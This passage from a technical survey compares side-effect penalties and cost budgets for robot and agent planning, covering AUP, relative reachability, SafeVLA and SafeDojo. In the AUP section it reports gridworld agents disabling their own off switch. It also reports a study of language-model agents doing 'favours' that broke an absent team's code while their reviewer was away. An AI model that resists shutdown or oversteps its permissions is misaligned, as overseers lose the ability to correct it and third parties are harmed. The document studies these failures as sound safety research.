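Subtracting one predicted position from the other combines two errors, so the difference along each axis has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ cm. The average length of a three-dimensional error of this kind is $\sqrt{8/\pi} \approx 1.6$ times that, or 2.26 cm. For 30 objects,

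$$D \approx 30 \times 2.26\ \text{cm} \approx 0.68\ \text{m}$$

The planner would see more than three times the 20 cm by which plan A really moves the toaster.

An error of 1 cm per axis, which corresponds to an average error of 16 mm per object, is realistic for long rollouts and pessimistic for short ones. *ORD-WM* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D world model that moves each object as a rigid body. In simulation, its predictions for points that had not moved drifted by 0.86 mm after ten steps and by 8.5 mm over whole recordings of about 170 steps. PointWorld, an earlier model that predicts the motion of individual points, drifted by 216 mm over whole recordings, or 19 mm after extra training on data from the same simulated tasks. With errors of 0.86 mm, the false total for 30 objects would be under 4 cm. But the model in *ORD-WM* treats every object as rigid and either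 free or fixed, so it can't represent a cupboard door, a towel or a spill. Video models can also add a nonexistent object to one rollout and not to the other.

The false 0.68 m is about the same for every plan that leaves the dock, so it favours staying in the dock but doesn't favour plan A over plan B. Staying there is identical to the baseline, so its penalty is zero if the planner reuses the same rollout. At a weight of 20 seconds per metre, the false total adds almost 14 seconds to every other plan's penalty. That total also varies by about 5 cm from one comparison to the next, which is enough to hide the movement of a nudged glass.

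Better prediction would not remove all such differences, because some of them are real. Moving an arm may send the cat in another direction, and the objects it touches then end up in different places. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that tips a very close election by serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, since many other trivial events could have done the same. Lindner and colleagues add that agents with more accurate models are more prone to this problem, because they foresee a large change after every action. A strong penalty then leads them to do nothing.

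### Thresholds, limits and shared randomness

The simplest remedy is to ignore small differences. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a general form of this, called coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of roughly measured features. In the kitchen, it could be a threshold on each object's displacement. The 1 cm threshold that Li and colleagues used would be far too low here, because about 28 of the 30 untouched objects would exceed it. At least one untouched object would exceed a 5 cm threshold in about one comparison in six, and a 6 cm threshold in about one in 75. But with a 6 cm threshold, the robot can push all 30 objects by just under 6 cm, or leave a glass overhanging the edge of the counter, without any penalty.

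Setting a separate limit for each object avoids adding up the noise. The planner could reject any plan that moves the toaster more than 20 cm or the glass more than 1 cm. The toaster's limit would work well despite the noise, but noise alone would exceed the glass's limit in 92% of comparisons. The fragile objects that most need a tight limit therefore can't have one. Someone also has to set the limits, and a plan that moves ten objects almost as far as their limits allow still passes.

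Using the same randomness in both rollouts reduces noise without hiding small movements. A program generates its random draws from a number called a seed, so two rollouts with the same seed receive the same draws. If the errors in the two rollouts have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $1-\rho$ times what it would be with independent errors. Yang and colleagues prove this for the scores of two equally variable plans, and the same arithmetic applies to positions. With $\rho = 0.99$, the false total falls from 68 cm to about 7 cm, and the toaster stands out.

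In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) used shared randomness to train a model. They copied a simulator's state, gave each copy a different first action, and ran all the copies for 12 steps with the same random draws and the same later actions. The model learned only the differences between the copies. It ranked actions better than models that predict the whole future, but the tests used simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker, rather than rooms full of objects.

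Yang and colleagues go further and predict which objects an action can reach, directly or through other objects. Anything that neither rollout reaches gets exactly the same position in both, so it adds no noise. Their paper contains proofs and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results yet. The method depends on finding every connection. If the model misses the cord between the toaster and a lamp, it will predict that pushing the toaster has no effect on the lamp.

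Shared seeds can't remove errors that depend on the action. If the model never predicts that a touched glass will tip, the glass stands upright in both rollouts and the difference is zero. More fundamentally, a seed in a world model doesn't correspond to anything known about the real kitchen. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The robot should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. It therefore has to compare its action with what this particular person was about to do. They suggest comparing outcomes under the same seed, but find it unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

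Yang and colleagues prove that recordings alone can't settle such cases. Suppose a glass breaks 10% of the time whether or not the robot acts. The robot may change nothing, because the glass would break on the same occasions either way, or it may break some glasses that would have survived and save others. The recordings would look the same, because each shows only what followed the action the robot took. Yet any estimate of how often an action makes things worse depends on which is true. One such estimate is the harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is the probability that an action that is better on average turns out worse than the alternative. A world model with a fixed seed will produce an estimate, but that estimate partly reflects how the designers built the model.

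Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead. The planner would run many rollouts of each kind and compare how often the glass breaks, which is 10% in both cases here. This requires no assumption about which occasions match, but a robot that breaks one glass and saves another would count as harmless. The planner must also compare frequencies rather than average positions, because plan C's broken glass would appear only as a 1.5 cm shift in the average.

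Another advantage of frequencies is that people can check them. *Kairos* (2026) proposes running different actions from matched or carefully reset starting states and comparing the real outcomes with the predicted ones. To check the baseline, people only need to put the objects back, leave the robot still and film what happens. This is much harder when the owner is in the room, because a person can't be returned to the same starting state.

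## Penalising the loss of future options

Another family of penalties ignores how far objects move and measures what a change makes harder to do afterwards. A broken glass matters more than a shifted toaster because nobody can drink from it again. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. The card may have moved less than a chair does when someone sits down, but its owner can't pay with it until somebody finds it.

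### Relative reachability

The crudest penalty depends only on whether the agent could still reach the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues found that it fails on the board where a box blocks the way, whichever baseline they used. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, because an agent that pushes it back ends up on the other side. Both routes therefore carry the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one, which jams the box in the corner. Similarly, once an agent has broken one vase, the penalty is already at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

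Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over every state the world could be in. It starts from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With $\gamma = 1$, only the probability of ever getting there matters. The penalty compares the actual state $s_t$ with the baseline $s'_t$:

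$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, while a box pushed to the right rules out fewer. With this penalty, the agent took the longer, safer path under all three baselines.

Counting states can produce odd penalties. Suppose the only things that can change in a room are a row of vases, each either intact or broken. Breaking a vase puts half of the remaining states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and about 0.001 for the tenth. An agent that has already broken several therefore has little reason to stop. The penalty also depends on how finely the designer describes each object. If a toaster has 1,000 possible positions and a glass is either intact or broken, the penalty is 0.999 for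 permanently jamming the toaster and 0.5 for breaking the glass. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from people, because people care about reaching some states much more than others.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each describing a goal other than the task. The agent does not pursue these goals, but the penalty grows with any change in how well it could pursue them:

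$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The action $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each state has one auxiliary goal, reaching that state.

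For the goals in their experiments, Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random, each giving every state an arbitrary value between 0 and 1. On the board with the box, as few as five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. A box stuck in a corner interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will usually also protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended but failed to specify.

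They tested the method on five boards.

| Board | Side effect to avoid | Task reward only | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a box into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person pacing back and forth | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the agent's own off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be destroyed | Passes | Fails | Passes |
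| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table overstates AUP's advantage over relative reachability. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with a baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode, which encourages offsetting, and penalised only losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five boards with AUP's settings.

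A penalty that counts only lost options doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. On the Correction board, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch only adds options and the penalty stays at zero. AUP penalises gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of penalty in their own experiments, but they warn that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. A robot would incur much the same penalty for clearing a blocked doorway as for blocking a clear one.

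AUP passes the Correction board only if it predicts far enough ahead. An agent using the simplest version, which compares one action with one step of inaction, disabled the switch. An auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on has a total value of 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step changes that value by only 1, because an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. The version in the table uses a perfect model to predict nine steps ahead, by which point an agent that kept waiting has been switched off.

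The weight $\lambda$ has an upper limit too. Reaching the goal square ends the episode and makes every auxiliary goal unreachable, so finishing the task earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. The agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

### Future tasks

Random goals are hard to justify to the owner of a kitchen. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave the idea a plainer basis, which is that side effects matter because somebody may want something else done in the same room later. Their agent receives an extra reward for leaving the room in a state from which it could do an unknown next task. When actions have certain outcomes, the reward at the end of the current task is

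$$r_{\text{future}} = \beta \sum_i F(i)\, \min\big(V_i(s_T),\, V_i(s'_T)\big)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i(s) = \gamma^{n}$ if that task takes $n$ steps from state $s$. The agent leaves the world in state $s_T$, and $s'_T$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing for the same time. Taking the smaller of $V_i(s_T)$ and $V_i(s'_T)$ limits the reward to what would have been possible by default, so the agent has no reason to take the sushi off the belt. Without this limit, it took the sushi in every episode.

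In such predictable worlds, the formula creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The formula's advantage is that $F$ is easy to interpret. Krakovna and colleagues treated every state as an equally likely goal, but a designer could instead estimate what a household is likely to ask for next.

They also tried boards with coins to collect and boxes in the way. Coins vanish when collected, so the task can't be done reversibly. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward when it collected its first coin, and then pushed every box into a position from which it couldn't be recovered. With two boxes, the future-task agent left none stuck. With three, the exact calculation ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra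 reward. Even on a simple board with one vase, where the exact method was perfect, the agent using the network caused 0.12 side effects per episode.

### The mug example with three goals

Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot chooses three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the robot does nothing, and compares the state at the end of each plan with the state that would have resulted from doing nothing.

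| Plan | Time | Use the toaster | Drink from the glass | Sit on the chair | Total loss | Expected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 s | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 m |
| B | 20 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 m |
| C | 15 s | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.015 m |

The 0.98 comes from assuming a discount factor of 0.99 and two extra steps to reach the shifted toaster. The 0.90 comes from a one in ten chance that the glass is gone. The order from best to worst is B, A, C by lost options and B, C, A by displacement.

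The difference affects which plan is chosen. If the planner minimises the time in seconds plus $w$ times the total loss, it chooses plan A when $w$ is below 400 and plan B when $w$ is above 400. It never chooses plan C, which it chose over a wide range of weights under the displacement penalty.

However, this good result depends on the list of goals. If the designer forgets "drink from the glass", plan C has no loss, and the robot chooses it at every weight above 150. If the goal is "drink from a glass" and the cupboard holds a dozen, breaking one causes almost no loss, which is reasonable for a cheap tumbler but wrong for an heirloom. A list of uses is still easier to write than a list of accidents, since one goal covers breaking the glass, losing it and filling it with flour.

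The baseline also affects how the plans rank. A stepwise baseline counts both of plan B's chair movements, so if each changes the value of sitting down by 0.02, plan B's total is 0.04 and it ranks behind plan A.

### SafeLife

In 2020 tests of AUP moved from boards with dozens of states to a game with billions. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) had introduced the game, which is based on Conway's Game of Life, where every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. An agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells, and a program generates each board. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, but they are fragile and often in the agent's way. The side-effect score compares the green cells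 after the agent's visit with how they would have been without it. The agent doesn't receive this score during training.

Learning random goals for every state would have taken far too long in such a large world. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent about a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect from any situation, and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. The comparison agent learned the task by a standard method with no penalty.

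| Boards | Reward relative to no penalty | Side effects relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, nothing random | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with sources of random new cells | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

These results vary with the boards used. In a separate set of runs on the first kind of board, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%.

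Turner and colleagues also tried a counterpart of the displacement penalty, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the boards without random cells, this agent avoided side effects at least as well as the AUP agent but earned less reward. On the boards with random cells, it usually earned no reward at all, presumably because the penalty kept growing whatever the agent did. AUP's advantage was therefore clearest in worlds that change by themselves, as a kitchen with people in it does.

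Several results remain unexplained. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although more had been better in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the value of nearly any goal, which would explain why one reward was enough but not why more made the results worse. Raising the penalty's weight too far made the agent stop moving. Turner and colleagues also scored the agents on their training boards, and side effects tended to increase with the number of boards.

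### Agents that work in text

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces each $Q_i$ with an arbitrary scoring function $q_i$, such as a smaller model's rating of how honest an action is. The penalty is the sum of the differences between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. This removes the hardest part of AUP, which is working out how well the agent could pursue other goals.

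They also adjust the weight during use. After each step,

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ measures the harm just observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is a step size. In a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations, an agent without oversight committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the measured rates were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. At the loosest target the agent scored about as well as without oversight, and at the strictest it lost roughly a quarter of its score.

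The update rule would suit a kitchen less well. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of 5%, one violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps undo the increase. A robot using this rule would have to break a glass before it became careful, and its caution would then slowly fade. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and that it assumes a harmless default action.

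Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a more direct penalty. Pairs of agents worked in a shared code repository while the reviewer who normally approved changes was unavailable. One agent would often edit its own files as a favour to the other, sometimes breaking the software of an absent third team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks on which agents did favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Harmful favours thus fell from about 34% of tasks to 17%. Feedback that identified which code had broken the third team's tests reduced them to 18%, while the agents helped more often than before. Both remedies relied on tests that detect the harm. AUP was meant to work without such tests, and this experiment doesn't show whether it could.

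### What a kitchen would require

Nobody seems to have published a test of relative reachability or AUP in a 3D simulator or on a real robot. Several obstacles make such a test difficult.

Computing relative reachability requires knowing which states the agent can reach from which others. Krakovna and colleagues' program recorded these connections as the agent moved between states, which works only if the agent visits the same states repeatedly. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that in a world with random events, nearly every state an agent visits is unique. Thirty objects with 100 possible positions each have $10^{60}$ arrangements, and the exact formula compares pairs of them. In a latent world model, "reaching" a state would have to mean getting close to it, but latent distance follows physical distance only over short ranges. A designer could instead test reachability by having the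 planner try to reach each state, but a failed attempt may only mean that the planner is weak. RoboJEPA failed in most of its pick-and-place trials, so its failures would be weak evidence that an object was out of reach.

AUP avoids comparing all pairs of states, but it needs auxiliary goals. The method used in SafeLife, which compresses each view into one number, may not transfer to robots. The number is likely to reflect whatever varies most between images, which in a robot's recordings is often its own arm. A penalty based on it could end up protecting the robot's ability to hold its arm in certain positions. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent could first train on useful tasks, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then use what it had learned about them as auxiliary goals. For a kitchen, this seems more promising than random goals.

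Each goal also adds computation. At five seconds per plan, roughly RoboJEPA's speed, checking 100 candidate plans against three goals by planning for each would take 25 minutes. A network trained in advance to estimate how achievable each goal is would take almost no time to run, and in SafeLife such a network raised the training time only from six to eight GPU-hours. But its estimates would have to be very accurate. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, independent for the plan and the baseline, three unaffected goals together produce an apparent loss of about 0.07 on average, compared with Plan A's real loss of 0.02.

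### The nearest tests on robots

*Anticipatory planning*, a related approach that has been tested in 3D simulation and on hardware, means choosing a way to finish the current task that also keeps the expected cost of the next one low. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives the example of a robot that moves a block out of its way and onto the spot the next task needs, and then has to move it again. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to objects with continuous positions in a physics simulator. A conventional planner proposed 100 plans for each task, and a trained network estimated the average cost of a follow-up task from where each plan would leave the objects.

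In one test a robot had to reach ten objects in random order, moving others aside where necessary. Over sequences of 20 tasks, the average cost per task fell from 56.1 to 37.8. In another test, where the tasks were loading and unloading a cabinet of mugs, bottles and bowls, the average cost fell by 16.7%. Dhakal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a real Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. The results show that a robot can estimate future costs quickly enough to choose between plans, but the planner worked from a list of objects and their positions, so it remains untested with a learned world model.

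This objective has no baseline, so it rewards the robot for changes that make future tasks easier. When Dhakal and colleagues gave the robot time to prepare before its first task, it moved the objects into a rough ring so that it could reach each of them directly, and the average cost fell to 9.5. In a home, the same objective would reward a robot for rearranging the furniture to suit its own tasks. The future-task formula prevents this by giving no credit for options that would not have existed by default.

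### Whose options

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent can do, but the three goals in the mug example are the owner's, since the robot does not need to drink or sit down. The agent's abilities and the owner's often overlap, and a broken glass is useless to both, but they can differ. If a tall robot puts the mug on the top shelf, it has hardly reduced its own options because it can fetch the mug again in seconds, but an owner who uses a wheelchair can no longer reach it.

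*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extended anticipatory planning to several robots with different abilities. In its simulated restaurant, only the cleaning robot can wash dishes. If it clears a table by leaving a dirty bowl on the counter, it finishes its own task quickly but leaves the cook with a blocked counter and no clean bowl. Each robot has its own trained estimate of future costs, and the acting robot adds up the estimates for all the robots. This reduced total cost by 6.7% compared with robots that considered only their own future tasks, and by 20.5% compared with robots that considered none. In a simulated home, where the two robots had similar abilities, the reductions were 4.5% and 10.4%. The sum could also include people's future costs, but someone would first have to estimate what each person can do and is likely to want. Talukder and colleagues could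 generate that information for robots by running a planner on the robots' assigned tasks.

A penalty calculated without considering people can also stop an agent from helping them. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built a gridworld in which a person is trapped inside a large vat, and smashing the vat is irreversible but the only way to free them. On one board the vat stood on the agent's shortest path. An agent with only its task reward smashed the vat to get through, and so freed the person in 98.7% of episodes. With a penalty like AUP's, it went around the vat and freed the person in 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the person's situation, and the rate rose to 99.8%. The agent estimated the improvement by imagining itself in the person's place, which it could do because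 it had been stuck in vats during training, whereas a household robot has no comparable experience of needing a chair or a glass of water.

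## Setting a budget for contact and damage

The penalties described so far all need a weight. Most owners couldn't say how many seconds of waiting they would accept to save a glass, but they may know how often they would put up with a broken one. A cost budget lets a designer specify that limit directly.

### A limit instead of a price

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. After each action the robot receives two separate numbers, a reward for progress on the task and a cost for harm. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

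$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward over an episode, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. A designer can also define several costs, each with its own budget.

In the mug example, suppose a broken glass counts as 1 unit of damage and everything else counts as 0. Plan C breaks the glass one time in ten, so its expected damage is 0.1. A breakage budget of 0.05 excludes plan C, while a budget of 0.2 allows it. The robot picks plan A under either budget, because A is faster and breaks nothing. If the owner adds a second budget of 10 cm for expected displacement, which rules out plan A, the robot chooses plan B when the breakage budget is 0.05 and plan C when it is 0.2.

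Training algorithms usually enforce the budget through a penalty whose weight changes as training goes on. The policy maximises $J_r - \lambda J_c$, and after each round the algorithm updates the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the reward is the number of seconds saved, $\alpha$ is 100, the budget is 0.05 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The robot begins with plan C, which is five seconds faster than plan B. Its cost is 0.05 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 5 per round. Once $\lambda$ passes 50, the penalty for a one in ten risk to the glass outweighs the five seconds saved, and the robot switches to plan B. The cost is now zero, so $\lambda$ falls and the robot switches back. It uses each plan about half the time, with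 an average cost of exactly 0.05, whereas a planner that checked each rollout against the limit would never choose plan C.

A fixed penalty keeps the weight on a broken glass constant and lets the risk of breakage vary between kitchens. At 60 seconds per glass, the robot prefers plan B in this kitchen. In a kitchen where moving the chair takes 30 seconds, the same penalty makes it choose plan C every time. With a budget, the multiplier would rise to 150 in that kitchen and the breakage rate would stay at 0.05. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that, under mild conditions, the procedure in theory reaches the best reward the budget allows. The main condition is that some policy stays strictly within the budget.

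Overman and Bayati adjust their weight by the same rule, but they do it while the agent is in use, whereas Lagrangian training normally adjusts the weight in a simulator, where no real glasses break.

### Rare but severe harm

A budget for average cost can admit a small chance of something terrible. Suppose that scalding a person costs 100, and compare three plans.

| Plan | Average cost | Average over the worst 1% of episodes | Worst case |
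|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves a scratch (cost 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Plan C, which breaks a glass one time in 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Scalds someone one time in 2,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 100 |

An average budget of 0.05 rejects plan C but allows the plan that may scald someone. A worst-case limit of 1 does the reverse, but it would also forbid a robot from carrying hot water at all, because an accident is always possible.

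One compromise is to limit the average cost over the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk that is widely used in finance. A limit of 2 on the average over the worst 1% of episodes excludes the scalding plan above, but would allow it if the chance of scalding fell to one in a million. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) developed training methods for this kind of limit and for chance constraints, which cap the probability that the total cost exceeds a given level. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), two later methods that limited cost in the worst episodes violated their constraints less often than methods that limited the average over all episodes.

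The probability of rare, severe harm is hard to estimate. Even with a perfect world model, 1,000 rollouts of the scalding plan would contain no scald 61% of the time. A world model that learned from recordings without any scalds might never predict one.

### Training in a simulator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied a cost budget to a vision-language-action policy for a simulated household robot. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It incurred costs for five kinds of event:

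- colliding in a tight corner;
- hitting something it had seen earlier but could no longer see;
- disturbing fragile items near its target;
- toppling something precarious, such as a knife on the edge of a table;
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

They started with a multiplier close to zero and a policy that could already do the tasks to some extent, which probably helped them avoid the failure that Ni and colleagues saw when they penalised an untrained robot. The table compares the result with FLaRe, which trains the same policy for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward at a fixed weight. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

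| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried other fixed weights, and every one that kept the cost within the budget gave a lower success rate than the adjustable multiplier. The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When the robot trained in single rooms without the five hazards, its cost on the first task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

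The budget applied to the average cost, but the extreme episodes improved too, and SafeVLA's highest cost in any test episode was about one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robots tasks they could not complete, FLaRe's policy had an average cost of 72 and SafeVLA's had 2.2, because SafeVLA's policy tended to stop exploring instead of bumping into things.

However, the total cost hides large differences between the hazards. Colliding in a corner adds 1 to the total for every step it lasts, while toppling a knife adds 1 in all, so ten steps of bumping against a wall count as much as ten toppled knives. Corners and out-of-view obstacles made up 96% of FLaRe's cost, and most of the improvement came from them. Contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per episode. These numbers are small and the rise may be chance, but a separate budget for stoves would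 forbid an increase that a single budget for the total would permit.

### Training in imagined video

SafeVLA's policy learns by colliding repeatedly in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this practice into a video world model. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy attempts the same task 16 times inside the world model. It issues eight control steps at a time. The world model, built on the video generator Wan 2.2, predicts the eight resulting frames, and the policy continues from the last of them.
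2. A success classifier estimates from each predicted frame whether the task is complete. The average over the rollout is its reward $r_i$.
3. A small network called the safety head reads the current latent state and the next eight actions, and outputs the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
4. The average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in the rollout is its cost $c_i$.
5. The algorithm standardises rewards and costs separately, subtracting the average of the 16 attempts and dividing by their standard deviation.
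6. It updates the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2))$, where $\bar c$ is the average cost of the 16 attempts and 0.2 is the budget.
7. It makes the actions in a rollout more or less likely according to the rollout's combined score, or advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Averaging only the riskiest steps keeps a brief collision from being diluted by the many safe steps in a long rollout. If a rollout of 240 steps contains eight steps of certain contact and no other risk, the average risk is 0.03 over all steps and 0.5 over the 16 riskiest.

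The separate standardisation follows *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which proves that if an algorithm adds reward and cost before standardising the sum, raising one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and of every other cost. Standardising separately removes this effect, but it also discards the absolute size of the costs. If all 16 attempts are nearly safe, the algorithm still penalises the least safe as strongly as if the attempts had differed widely in safety.

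SafeDojo's budget allows rollouts that would count as unsafe in testing, where a single contact makes an attempt unsafe. A rollout with three steps of certain contact and no other risk has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. The budget also applies to the safety head's estimates, not to real contacts. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the allowance, but in the simulator SafeDojo's policies collided in 27% of episodes on the kind of scene they had trained on. The paper acknowledges that meeting the predicted budget doesn't establish that the robot meets one in use. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues more broadly that penalties on expected total cost often leave violations in place or make robots too cautious.

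The adjustable multiplier also did not remove the need to choose a weight. On one task, the collision-free success rate was 38% when $\lambda$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, 48% at 0.3 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and a cost 0.1 away from the budget changes $\lambda$ by just 0.005 per update. With a starting value of 0.3, the rate was 48% when the multiplier could adjust and 46% when it was fixed. Removing the safety head made more difference, lowering the rate from 48% to 38%.

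### Results on SafeLIBERO and a real arm

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* introduced. It adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and at Level II it stands further away, in the robot's path. Each task has 50 episodes per level, which makes 1,600 episodes in total. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still complete the task.

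All the methods below started from OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained on collision-free demonstrations, and none were trained on Level II. WMPO trains the policy in a world model for task success alone, while AEGIS is a filter that corrects the policy's actions as it runs. The cells show the share of episodes with task success, with success and no collision, and with no collision regardless of success.

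| Method | Level I: success / safe success / no collision | Level II: success / safe success / no collision |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% / 39.0% / 63.9% | 52.1% / 43.4% / 70.6% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% / 28.5% / 81.5% | 33.1% / 30.5% / 88.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% / 44.9% / 64.4% | 55.8% / 46.1% / 68.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% / 45.0% / 71.3% | 56.5% / 49.5% / 75.9% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% / 53.3% / 72.8% | 57.0% / 49.6% / 73.8% |

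At Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was eight percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, mainly because it completed more tasks. It avoided collisions only slightly more often, and about 17% of each method's successes involved a collision. At Level II, SafeDojo's lead in safe success was one episode in 800, and it collided more often than SafeVLA. On the Level II tasks of putting groceries in a basket one at a time, SafeDojo's safe success rate was 55.5%, below SafeVLA's 62.5% and the 57.5% of the policy trained only on demonstrations. AEGIS had by far the fewest collisions at both levels, but it completed only a third of the tasks.

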